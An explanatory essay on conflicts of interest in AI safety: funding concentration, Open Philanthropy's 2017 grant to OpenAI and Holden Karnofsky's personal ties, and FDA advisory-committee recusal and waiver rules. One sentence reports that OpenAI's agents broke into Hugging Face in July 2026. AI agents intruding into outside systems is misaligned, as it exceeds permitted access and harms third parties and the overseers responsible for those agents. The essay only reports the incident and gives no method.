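# Managing conflicts of interest in the AI safety community

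## What a conflict of interest is, and why AI safety has so many

A person has a conflict of interest when some other interest might influence their judgement on an official task. Judges, doctors, auditors and scientists all work under rules about such conflicts. These conflicts also matter in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, because people from the field now test new models, advise governments, sit on expert panels and decide which research gets money. Many of them have also worked for the companies they assess or taken grants from the same few donors, and some share friends, a home or a family with the people whose work they judge.

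### Conflict, bias and misconduct

*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (National Academies, 2009), by a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, gives an influential definition. It distinguishes a person's primary interest, which is whatever the job exists to serve, such as the welfare of patients or the soundness of research, from secondary interests, which are other things the person stands to gain or protect. These include money, professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues. A conflict of interest is the risk that a secondary interest will get more weight than it should. The committee drew on *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by the Harvard political philosopher Dennis Thompson.

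Most secondary interests are legitimate. Rules focus on money because officials can measure and compare it, and the committee said explicitly that money does not necessarily corrupt more than friendship or ambition does.

Suppose a teacher has to mark her own son's exam. She has a conflict of interest as soon as she receives it, however fairly she marks. A colleague who believes that no essay without footnotes deserves a pass has a bias, which is a strongly held view with no personal gain at stake. If the mother gives her son marks he did not earn, she commits misconduct, and the school needs to hold a disciplinary hearing.

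Many people in AI safety have strong opinions, so it is important to distinguish bias from conflict of interest. Someone who has argued for years that AI could cause human extinction, or that such fears are overblown, has a bias, but this does not by itself create a conflict. If the person's job or reputation depends on the view, they also have a secondary interest. The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, issued in January 2026 by the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, treats bias and conflict separately. Members of the network's study panels will sign a statement that they have no unacceptable conflicts. The statement does not cover bias, which the network considers too subjective to judge, and a panel may even want one strong view to balance another.

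People who learn that they have a conflict often reply that it would never sway them. Thompson and Archon Fung, also of Harvard, call this the "honesty claim" and consider it a mistake, as Daniel Harsha reports in *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest*. The 2009 committee had already explained why: outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, and a serious attempt would intrude on the privacy of everyone involved. A related reply is "judge my decision, not my finances". But many of the people a decision affects cannot assess it, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. This problem seems especially important in AI safety, where a mistaken finding that a model is safe may come to light only once the model is in use.

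US government practice also recognizes "appearance issues", which are relationships that could make a reasonable person doubt someone's impartiality but are not disqualifying financial conflicts. The 2009 committee distrusted such categories. It argued that every conflict concerns how a situation looks to people who cannot see motives, and that a loose idea of "appearance" lets people treat uninformed suspicion as an accusation. The objection has some merit, but ties to friends and former employers often raise doubts that a rule about shareholdings would miss.

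### Four remedies

Disclosure means reporting an interest, either confidentially to a reviewing body or publicly. Experts usually fill in a declaration of interests, a form covering jobs, funding, investments and family. For 2021, the US government had about 29,000 public filers and 343,000 confidential ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure* (2023). Disclosure is only a small burden on the person making it, which Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* gives as one reason for its popularity. But it leaves the interest in place, so somebody else has to work out how far to discount the advice.

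Recusal means excluding a person from a discussion, task or vote because of an interest. The teacher recuses herself by handing her son's paper to a colleague. When a panel member is recused, the panel loses that person's knowledge. *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*, guidance for US officials from the Office of Government Ethics, also warns that recusal may not be suitable when the work is central to the job or no one else can readily take it on. For example, an official whose main task is to oversee one AI company cannot sensibly step back from every matter that concerns it.

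A waiver is an institution's formal decision to let a person with a financial conflict take part, usually because it needs the person's expertise or the interest is small. US agencies generally consider an individual waiver only when no standing exemption solves the problem and neither recusal nor divestment is reasonable. A waiver lets the institution keep its expert, but the risk remains, and the institution has formally accepted it.

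Divestment means selling or giving up the interest that causes the conflict. The owner bears the expense, though US officials can defer capital gains tax if they obtain a certificate before selling and reinvest in permitted property. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that called itself Open Philanthropy until late 2025, uses a version of this remedy. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it and Good Ventures, the foundation of its main donors, by default donate their equity in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in companies that their policy grants might affect. Divestment can't remove conflicts that come from family, close friendships or years with a former employer.

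### A small field with few funders

In 2025 AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff (about 600 of them in technical research), up from a total of about 400 in 2022. The true number is higher, because this count misses academics and others who do relevant work without calling it AI safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) used a rough estimate of company staffing to suggest that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Training programmes are widening the pool quickly, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows due to finish in 2026. But many fellows are junior, and oversight panels tend to want people with long experience.

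The money is more concentrated than the people. Coefficient Giving supplied $409 million of the roughly $566 million that the funders in Manifund's bulletin gave in 2025, or about 72 per cent. Its expected share for 2026 is about 54 per cent. Both percentages are rough because some grants appear under two funders and several amounts are estimates. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and are on track to pass $1 billion in 2026.

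Although the share is falling, some of the new money comes from donors with a stake in AI. The second-largest giver on the 2026 list, at an expected $250 million, is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large part of OpenAI. Separate funds can also share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, also put $29 million into the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and is one of the backers of Lightcone Commons, a new grant platform. Coefficient Giving has been broadening its own donor base, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million, across all its causes, from donors other than Good Ventures.

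In early 2026, perhaps 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide worked on AI safety, so few people decide where this money goes. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This change was meant to speed up grants, and it does, but it presumably also leaves fewer colleagues who could notice a tie between grantmaker and applicant.

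Much of the field is based in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Nobody seems to have published a count of safety jobs by city, but figures for AI jobs in general give a rough idea. In *AI Engineering* (2026), a job-board tally from April, 48 per cent of the 4,931 AI openings with a usable location were in the Bay Area and 5.6 per cent were in London. San Francisco's pull is still growing. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers and makes grants, moved its headquarters there in 2026 and is building a campus for more than 200 people, and all 15 of the OpenAI Foundation's advertised jobs are in the city. London has the UK government's AI Security Institute. Members of the community have described a Berkeley scene in which researchers and grantmakers work in the same offices, go to the same parties and sometimes date. Ties of this kind were already on record in 2017, when Open Philanthropy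 made a grant to OpenAI.

Staff also move between AI companies, funders, governments and third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test a company's models or review its safety claims. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at the foundation Schmidt Sciences, left in July 2026 for the OpenAI Foundation, which also hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on AI and disease. Coefficient Giving has encouraged people at frontier AI companies to leave and start safety projects, which it offers to fund. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Ben Smith of Semafor in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) that government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that regulators could later hire the experts whom philanthropy supports now.

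Institutions have close ties to one another, as people do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the UK institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million. A researcher could train on a philanthropic grant, join an AI company, leave with some of its shares, test the company's next model while working for an evaluator, and then advise a ministry on the results, while keeping mostly the same friends.

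### Whether insiders can check insiders

Someone who has helped train a large model knows where problems tend to go unnoticed and which of a company's assurances are easy to give. Over the same years, they form friendships and loyalties, and sometimes acquire a financial stake. It is hard to gain the knowledge without some of these ties.

The InterAcademy Partnership takes this as a reason for flexibility. It observes in its policy that the most competent people in a field often hold several positions in it, and that a position that looks like a conflict may give a panel insight it needs. The Partnership therefore rejects rigid standards and decides case by case, relying heavily on the nominating academy because it knows the candidate. Fung and Thompson oppose lax rules but also see a danger in strict ones. They cite an education economist whom the US government barred from working on student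 loan policy because she, like tens of millions of Americans, had student debt. Such rules can discourage capable people from public service and discredit sensible rules too.

A rule could bar people from judging any Coefficient Giving grantee if their own employer had received money from the funder in the past three years. Given the funder's share of total funding, such a rule would probably exclude a large part of the non-profit AI safety field. Many of the remaining specialists would be employees of AI companies, who have a more direct stake in the outcome.

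Still, the prediction that panels would be empty depends on who counts as qualified. University researchers, security engineers, statisticians and auditors from other industries could judge much of the evidence about an AI system if they had time and access. An academy that knows its nominee well enough to vouch for him is also rather close to him.

People who doubt that insiders can check insiders put less weight on good character. The 2009 committee wrote that people can be influenced without noticing it, and research suggests that even small gifts may affect decisions. The committee valued independent review as a safeguard but insisted that reviewers have no conflicts of their own, which will often be difficult to achieve in AI safety. Critics within the community add that an organisation that depends on money from a company's shareholders may slowly lose the ability to conclude that the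 company should stop, even if it never publishes a slanted report, and that nobody will find out until that conclusion is needed. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* makes a related financial argument, that a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI.

Berger answers that philanthropy filled a gap. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the breach, and one was Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee. Berger said that without philanthropic support, that kind of infrastructure would not exist and government would have moved more slowly, and that nobody should want the companies to regulate themselves. This is a good defence of having funded the work, but it leaves open who should check the work and how much close ties distort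 judgement in practice. Studies of peer review offer some evidence on the second question.

Conflicts also differ in severity, and much of the disagreement is about how severe a given case is. According to the 2009 committee, the likelihood of undue influence depends on the value of the secondary interest, the length and depth of the relationship, and the person's discretion. The seriousness of the possible harm depends on the importance of the primary interest, the reach of the consequences, and how accountable the person is to others. A graduate student who once took a travel grant from an AI company and now checks a few answers in a large test has a mild conflict by almost all of these measures. An evaluator who holds shares in the company and decides nearly alone whether its next model is safe to release has a severe conflict by all of them.

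The committee did not think a serious conflict should always lead to exclusion. It suggested that a scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery might help design an early clinical trial if that involvement is necessary for safety, though such cases should be exceptional. An AI panel could similarly question the engineer who built a system but not let her vote. This works only if the voting members know enough to notice what she leaves out, and a fair number of people with that knowledge used to work with her.

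## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a young non-profit research laboratory. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed on its grant page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

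The grant was large for both Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so it spent roughly $32 million in total. The grant averaged $10 million a year, which would have covered almost a third of that.

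### What the funder published

Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", above all the chance to influence how OpenAI approached safety and governance. It thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good too. It also recorded a disagreement with OpenAI's emphasis, at its launch, on distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks or might increase them, for instance if laboratories needed to keep some breakthroughs secret.

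The page lists Karnofsky as the grant investigator, the staff member who examines a proposal and makes the case for it. According to Open Philanthropy, OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. Its staff then visited OpenAI, talked to the leadership, and consulted other AI organisations and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers, but Open Philanthropy did not explain whether it had consulted them about this grant or how much weight it gave their opinions.

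The page discloses the ties but not how anyone handled them. It leaves out who gave final approval, whether anyone without a personal tie reviewed the case, and whether Karnofsky stepped back from any part of it.

### The argument against recusing friends

Karnofsky had already explained why he did not want a strict rule. In an essay on "hits-based giving" for Open Philanthropy, he argued that a funder should be willing to back projects that will probably fail if the rare success is big enough. For example, a $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. If a handful of grants produce most of the good, a rule that excludes even one of them sacrifices a lot of good.

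He applied this to his own life. He belonged to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and had made friends and shared a house with others in it. Asking his friends to recuse themselves from advising him or seeking grants would have shut out some of the people whose opinions he valued most. He accepted that these friendships create "a greatly elevated risk" that staff are not objective, and listed five safeguards. Staff should tell decision-makers about relevant connections, look for the best opposing arguments, understand the main issues themselves, ask how their relationships might distort their view, and get input from colleagues without such ties.

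The essay makes a good case for listening to friends but a weaker one for letting a person with close ties lead the investigation, since a colleague could consult the same friends and then write the recommendation. Hits-based giving also makes favouritism harder to detect. A funder that expects nine grants in ten to fail can't learn much from the failure of a grant to a friend, so it needs to be more careful about how it decides to make the grant.

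### The end of public disclosure

From August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally left relationships out of its public write-ups. It also removed most of the old disclosures from its website, keeping a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed in order to understand a grant. Under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, investigators still had to report relevant relationships internally, and the people who approved grants considered them before deciding.

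Open Philanthropy gave privacy as its main reason. It had come to think that some disclosures intruded needlessly on its staff and the people it funded. This is a fair concern. A grantmaker can agree to disclose her relationship, but her partner may work for a small organisation that needs the grant and may not feel free to object. In a later online discussion of the funder's conflicts of interest, one participant asked another to delete a reference to a couple who had not agreed to be mentioned.

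Critics answered that Open Philanthropy could now make a grant in the same circumstances as the OpenAI grant without disclosing those circumstances. One pointed out that the 2017 disclosure might have stayed public only because people were already talking about it. As a compromise, the funder could have disclosed, without naming anyone, that an investigator had a close tie to a grantee's leadership and that an unconnected colleague had reviewed the grant. But in a field this small, readers would often guess who the investigator was.

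The change also skews the public debate. Outsiders can argue about the OpenAI grant because the funder was unusually open about it, but they would mostly be unaware of any later grants with similar ties.

### What staff must report now

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* publicly summarizes the funder's internal rules. Each grant investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that could overlap with their grants. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, anyone who supports them financially, former employers, and professional mentors and mentees. Investigators update it at least once a year and should report a tie if in doubt.

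The legal team reviews the list, consults the leadership and sometimes the investigator, and recommends a remedy. It may only have the investigator tell the grant's other approvers about the conflict. For a more serious conflict, it can require an independent reviewer to evaluate the proposal or the investigator to withdraw. The choice depends on how intense the conflict is, how likely it is to impair judgement or look unfair, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. At the start of each investigation or renewal, the investigator must make sure that their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and the steps required.

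No relationship, not even marriage, automatically leads to recusal. An investigator whose husband runs an applicant organisation would presumably have to withdraw, but the summary leaves that decision to the lawyers. In the 2025 version, Open Philanthropy gave a spouse who is an executive at a grantee as an example of a conflict, and its lawyers listed the "material conflicts" that the investigator had to act on. The current summary omits both the example and the list. This may only be an editing change, since the summary still refers to required steps.

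The rule about alternative reviewers could work badly in a small field, because its remedy may be mildest where nearly everyone knows everyone. A typical grant has only one other approver, so "disclosing the conflict to other approvers" may mean telling a single colleague.

The funder has also become warier of board seats since 2017, when one was a large part of what it wanted from the grant. It now generally discourages staff from joining non-profit boards, especially those of grantees, because a director's duties of loyalty and confidentiality may conflict with grantmaking work. It suggests they attend as observers or give detailed feedback instead, though it still allows board service under certain conditions.

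It is hard to say how these rules would have applied to Karnofsky. He would have had to report his fiancée, her brother and probably his other housemate, and the lawyers might well have asked for an independent reviewer. But he ran the organisation, and the lawyers are supposed to consult the leadership about a conflict. The public summary includes no separate procedure for the leader's own conflicts.

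### From OpenAI's board to Anthropic

The ties soon went beyond those disclosed in 2017. Daniela Amodei went to work at OpenAI, and after Karnofsky joined the board, OpenAI promoted her and her brother to vice president. Karnofsky was then helping to oversee an organisation whose senior managers included his partner and her brother. One critic later wrote that, as far as they knew, Open Philanthropy had not reported this publicly. Some critics find the promotions suspicious, but nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI promoted the two because of the grant.

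In late 2020 the Amodeis left with several colleagues to found Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that they left partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too focused on commercial products. Karnofsky stepped down from OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict because his wife had helped to start another AI company. Stepping down was proper, but it gave up the board position that Open Philanthropy had valued highly. Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year.

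Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Critics cite this as another conflict of interest. Others reply that the money did not go through Open Philanthropy, so its grantmaking rules did not apply. They are right about the rules, but it is not publicly known whether Open Philanthropy's staff advised Moskovitz on the investment.

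In 2023 Karnofsky took leave to work on safety standards for AI companies. He wrote in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he hoped major companies would agree not to build or release systems that tests showed were too dangerous. By then his wife was president of Anthropic, one of those companies. When a reader asked how he would handle this, he said that she had made a legally non-binding pledge to give 80 per cent of her Anthropic equity to charity, but had not pledged any of her OpenAI equity. He regularly disclosed the conflict at the start of meetings, and he said he might only give advice or stop working on the subject entirely. He also noted that much of the advice on such standards would come from AI companies' employees, who had a more direct conflict than he did.

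In *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) announced his move that July from co-chief executive to Director of AI Strategy. He left the funder in April 2024 to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, according to Berger (2024) in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage.

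Someone then asked whether his wife would sell her shares, since he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development. He replied that she had no immediate plan to sell all of them, that it was her decision, and that the shares carried important voting rights. He also doubted that a sale would help much, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the president of an AI company, "equity or no". He thought most of the policies he favoured would, if anything, reduce the value of the shares, but he did not expect this to reassure everyone.

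Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the appointment but confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman. He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the risks of increasingly powerful models. He reports to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, rather than to his own wife.

In July 2025 Karnofsky discussed his finances with Rob Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Wiblin put the family's stake in Anthropic at tens and conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the worry about bias "totally legitimate". He said he had never cared much about money, a version of the honesty claim, but did not expect people to believe him. He wanted them to judge his arguments and allow for his incentives. Wiblin objected that outsiders often lack the information to do that,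 and Karnofsky more or less agreed. His position has become simpler in one respect, because everyone who hears him now knows he is an Anthropic employee. His connection to the company was less obvious when he worked for a funder or a think tank.

### Did the money follow friendship?

Some critics accept that Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for the OpenAI grant were sensible. But they argue that the decision was close, that it may have been one of the most consequential the funder ever made, and that a small unconscious bias can change the outcome of a close decision. They think Karnofsky's sincere belief in the grant does not matter, because no one is reliably immune to a conflict of interest so personal.

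Hoffman thought the two organisations were exchanging approval. He reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project. But a grant worth almost a third of a year's spending does not look trivial, even if OpenAI's original backers had talked of giving up to $1 billion.

Karnofsky defended the grant in a January 2023 podcast interview with Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He said the grant was partly meant to give Open Philanthropy a few years on OpenAI's board at a crucial early stage. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but rejected the claim that OpenAI had been bad for the world. He also did not consider the grant one of Open Philanthropy's worse ones.

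In the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant, who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, said that Karnofsky had used the seat to raise safety and governance concerns and to get OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The participant admitted that it is hard to show what difference any one director makes. The participant also said that OpenAI would certainly have started without the grant, and would probably just have raised more money and set up its for-profit company sooner.

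Another participant was less sure that the money made so little difference, and compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough. With no other money, $30 million would give OpenAI a 26 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough. If OpenAI already had $100 million, the grant would raise its chances from about 63 to 73 per cent, and if it had $1 billion, the grant would add almost nothing. The first participant thought this was a bad analogy because they had seen investors repeatedly fund another research laboratory on the strength of a good story and modest progress.

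Whether the grant was wise is a separate question from whether friendship influenced it. Someone with no friends at OpenAI could have supported the grant on strategic grounds, but Karnofsky might still have found the case less convincing if strangers had worked there. The friendships may also have been useful, because a funder is more likely to influence a laboratory if it knows and trusts the people inside.

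Defenders of the funder's general approach also stress the drawbacks of stricter rules. In a wider debate about its grantmaking, one critic claimed that close ties to its staff greatly improve an applicant's chances and seem almost necessary. A commenter who had spent time in Berkeley instead attributed these ties to the close social scene there. People who care about AI safety move to Berkeley because their colleagues have, the commenter said, and those who have been around longest tend to run research organisations or make grants. People may therefore end up dating a grantmaker unless they make an effort to look outside the community. If the funder refused to support any organisation with such a tie, many of its grantmakers could not date anyone in their social circle. Another commenter noted that grantmakers can favour friends as easily as lovers, and that a ban covering friends would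 be nearly unworkable.

I find this persuasive against a ban on grants but not against recusal. A grantmaker can date an applicant if someone else handles the application. Recusal is harder when most of the applicants are her friends and her colleagues know them just as well. The funder may then need to pay an outsider to review the larger grants.

Better evidence could settle much of the dispute. The internal recommendation and approval records would show who supported the grant, who objected, and whether anyone without ties to OpenAI had examined it independently. Board minutes would help show what Karnofsky achieved on OpenAI's board, but neither they nor later events would reveal why he recommended the grant. In November 2023 the board, including Toner, dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Some critics conclude that Open Philanthropy's influence on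 OpenAI's governance was worth little, while others reply that it briefly seemed quite possible that Altman would not return.

To test the wider claim, a researcher could take several hundred past applications, have outside experts rate them without seeing the names, and check whether applicants with ties to the funder's staff got money more often than others with the same rating. A gap would not prove favouritism, because grantmakers may know things about their friends' abilities that an application does not show. If that were the explanation, the friends' projects should turn out better than others with the same rating. Comparing outcomes would require many grants, since in hits-based giving a few successes can dominate the average. Coefficient Giving has the applications and its investigators' lists of relationships, and could let an outside researcher use them without publishing any names.

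## FDA advisory committees: the rules on recusal and waivers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs and medical devices may go on sale, also has to decide what to do about its outside advisers' ties. Coefficient Giving's lawyers make such decisions about grantmakers in private, but the FDA has to publish some of its decisions, and a criminal law limits what it can allow. The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, whose members are mostly doctors, statisticians and other specialists. They discuss products in public and often vote on whether the agency should approve them, though the agency makes the final decision.

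### From invitation to meeting

Before a meeting about a drug, FDA staff decide on the topic and the expertise they need, and then invite members. Most members serve terms of up to four years, but the FDA can also appoint someone for a single meeting. Members are generally "special government employees", who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year and are subject to the same criminal conflict-of-interest law as full-time officials.

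Each member fills in a confidential declaration of interests. It covers current investments, jobs, consulting, grants and contracts linked to the meeting's topic, including those of a spouse, dependent child or business partner. Members also report speaking, writing and expert-witness work from the last 12 months, and any other relationship that might create the appearance of a conflict. The form sets no look-back period for these other relationships, so members have to judge how far back to go.

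The FDA does not check members' answers about their interests against other sources. Its officials called such sources unreliable or not directly relevant, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. The procedure therefore depends on members remembering their interests and reporting them honestly.

Ethics staff review the form. If they find a financial conflict or an appearance issue, they and the staff who organise the meeting can either recuse the member, with or without a replacement, or seek formal permission for the member to take part. That permission is a waiver for a financial conflict and an appearance authorization for an appearance issue.

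The U.S. Code's *Food and Drugs* title normally requires the FDA to post each waiver on its website at least 15 days before the meeting, with the type and size of the interest and the reasons for allowing it. An official also announces the waiver at the start of the meeting, and the announcement goes into the public transcript.

### Whose interests count

Under 18 U.S.C. § 208, it is a crime for federal employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The law also counts the interests of certain others, including an employee's spouse, minor children and employer, as the employee's own.

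There are two kinds of waiver. Section 208(b)(1) lets the official who appointed an employee grant one if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the employee's work. Section 208(b)(3) applies only to special government employees on advisory committees, and allows a waiver if the need for the person outweighs the potential for a conflict. An expert whose shareholding is too large for the first kind could therefore still receive the second if they were hard enough to replace. The Office of Government Ethics has also exempted some interests in advance as too remote or trivial to matter.

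The regulation 5 CFR 2635.502 governs appearance issues (Office of Government Ethics, *Personal and business relationships*, 2025). The test is whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question the employee's impartiality. The regulation covers many people whom the criminal law does not.

| Person or organisation | Criminal law (section 208) | Appearance rule (section 2635.502) |
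|---|---|---|
| Spouse or minor child | Their financial interests count as the employee's own | Their employer also counts if it is a party to the matter |
| Unmarried partner or housemate | Not on the list | Counts as a member of the household |
| Parent, adult child or other relative | Not on the list | Counts if the relationship is close and the relative is a party or represents one; a parent's or child's employer counts too |
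| Close friend | Not on the list | Not on the list, but the employee can raise the tie under a general clause |
| Former employer | Not on the list | Counts for one year |
| Possible future employer | Counts once they are negotiating or have an arrangement | Separate rules apply |

The regulation treats household members more strictly than other relatives. The Office of Government Ethics' *Employee's Obligation under 5 C.F.R. § 2635.502(a)* (1994) explains that a relative's financial interest does not by itself trigger the test unless the relative lives with the employee. For example, an official must apply the test if her housemate owns shares in a company, but not just because her brother across town owns them. The distinction would matter in AI safety, where colleagues sometimes share houses.

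The regulation includes an example about friendship. A defence official leads the testing of a new jet engine, and his lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. The friend is not on the regulation's list, but the official could reasonably conclude that he should stop working on the engine. But he has to raise the problem himself, and old friends may find it hard to see how their friendship looks to others.

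The appearance rule is also narrower than the criminal law in that it mainly covers matters involving specific parties, such as one company's application. For example, an official can help draft a safety law that affects thousands of employers even if one of them employs her husband as an administrative assistant.

An agency can authorize someone with an appearance issue to take part if the government's interest in their participation outweighs the concern about the agency's integrity. It may consider the nature of the relationship, the person's role and discretion, the sensitivity of the matter, and how hard it would be to reassign the work. For example, a financial regulator would probably not let a new employee join an insider-trading investigation of the brokerage she just left, but it might let her review one of the brokerage's routine filings.

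The agency may not consider an employee's reputation for honesty. This rules out the "honesty claim" that Thompson and Fung criticize, and means colleagues don't have to judge one another's character. Political, religious and moral views are not grounds for recusal either, so the rule mostly doesn't address bias.

### A waiver for a spine surgeon

In January 2025 an FDA committee met to discuss condoliase, an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc. One of the temporary voting members was John Kirkpatrick, an orthopaedic surgeon at a veterans' hospital in Florida. He owned shares worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two companies that competed with the drug's maker, Seikagaku.

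Kirkpatrick was a regular federal employee, so the FDA could not use the more flexible test for special government employees. It had to find that his shares were too small to be likely to affect his work. Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, made that finding in *Waiver to Allow Participation in a Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee* (2024). The FDA also considered, as GAO notes, that the shares made up less than 5 per cent of Kirkpatrick's investments outside property.

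Much of the memo is about the panel's need for Kirkpatrick, even though the legal test is about the size of his interest. He would be one of only two surgeons on the panel, and Califf wrote that a fair balance required both an orthopaedic surgeon and a neurosurgeon. Califf also cited the public importance of the topic. Between 13 and 40 per cent of people have this kind of pain at some point, and a non-opioid treatment would fit the government's efforts against the opioid epidemic.

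The reasoning seems fair to me, with two reservations. A holding's percentage of someone's wealth is a sensible measure of temptation, but it favours the rich. A holding of $40,000 is 4 per cent of a million-dollar portfolio and 40 per cent of a $100,000 one, so a senior surgeon could pass and a junior one fail with the same holding. Early employees of an AI company might do badly on this measure even if they were well off, because most of their wealth may be in its shares. The memo also omits how hard the FDA looked for another spine surgeon without such shares.

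The FDA posted the waiver 18 days before the meeting. The waiver form has an option to let a member speak without voting, but the FDA allowed Kirkpatrick to participate fully. At the start of the meeting, an official named him and stated the value of his shares (FDA, 2025). Any incentive he felt was to oppose the drug, since its success might have hurt its competitors. People who worry about drug companies' influence usually imagine a bias in the drug's favor.

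Other people in the room faced weaker rules. A biotech chief executive sat with the committee as a non-voting industry representative, a role exempt from the conflict rules. Seikagaku had paid its outside experts for their time and expenses. The chair encouraged speakers to disclose financial ties to the company but said they could speak without doing so.

### The audit of opioid meetings

Some members of Congress suspected that drug companies had too much influence on committees that discuss opioid painkillers, so GAO examined the 17 meetings that the two relevant committees held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA sent 496 invitations to these meetings, about 29 per meeting. These resulted in 15 recusals, one waiver (Kirkpatrick's) and seven appearance authorizations.

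Only about 3 per cent of the invitations ended in a recusal, including voluntary recusals. The rate was somewhat higher for the FDA's other drug committees, which had 123 recusals from 2,566 invitations, or nearly 5 per cent, up to September 2024. Among these, the cancer committee had unusually high numbers, with 57 recusals from 673 invitations and 24 of the group's 51 waivers, presumably because many leading cancer specialists work with drug companies. These rates may understate the problem a little, since staff can avoid inviting people they expect to have a conflict.

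Across the FDA, conflicts appear to be a minor obstacle to filling a meeting. In the year to September 2024 the agency contacted 762 people about serving at its meetings, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024's Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*. Of these, 49 did not serve because of potential conflicts and 264 did not serve for other reasons. The other 449 took part, 12 of them with waivers. But an AI panel that needed people with experience of frontier models would have far fewer candidates than the FDA, which can draw on the whole American medical profession.

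The FDA publishes waivers but not appearance authorizations. FDA officials told GAO that ethics regulations generally forbid them to release information from members' confidential declarations, and that only waivers have a separate rule requiring publication. The officials told GAO that the FDA granted 123 authorizations across all its committees between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. The FDA's annual reports show 111 waivers over the same period, so more than half of the permissions it granted were not made public.

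This secrecy protects relatives and friends who did not apply to be advisers, which was also Open Philanthropy's reason for ending its public disclosures. But an outsider can learn that a surgeon on a committee owns $25,000 of shares without learning that another member's sister works for the applicant. Many of the ties in AI safety are personal, so copying the FDA's system would leave out much of what critics want to know.

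GAO's main criticism was that outsiders cannot tell how the FDA decides. In 2008 the agency published ten-step guidance for judging whether a member had a financial conflict and whether the need for the member outweighed it. It withdrew the guidance in 2019 to update it for a 2012 change in the law and changes in its own policies, but had not published a replacement by March 2026. Officials had told GAO in July 2025 that a draft was under internal review. The 2012 law also required guidance on how the FDA treats disclosed interests that do not disqualify a member, but the agency had still not published any after more than 13 years.

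The criminal law still applied, and GAO did not find that the FDA had wrongly let anyone take part. But without the steps, a rejected expert can't easily tell whether the FDA was more lenient with a colleague who held similar shares. GAO recommended that the FDA set a date for the new guidance, explain its current method in the meantime, and publish its rules for guest speakers. The health department, which includes the FDA, agreed.

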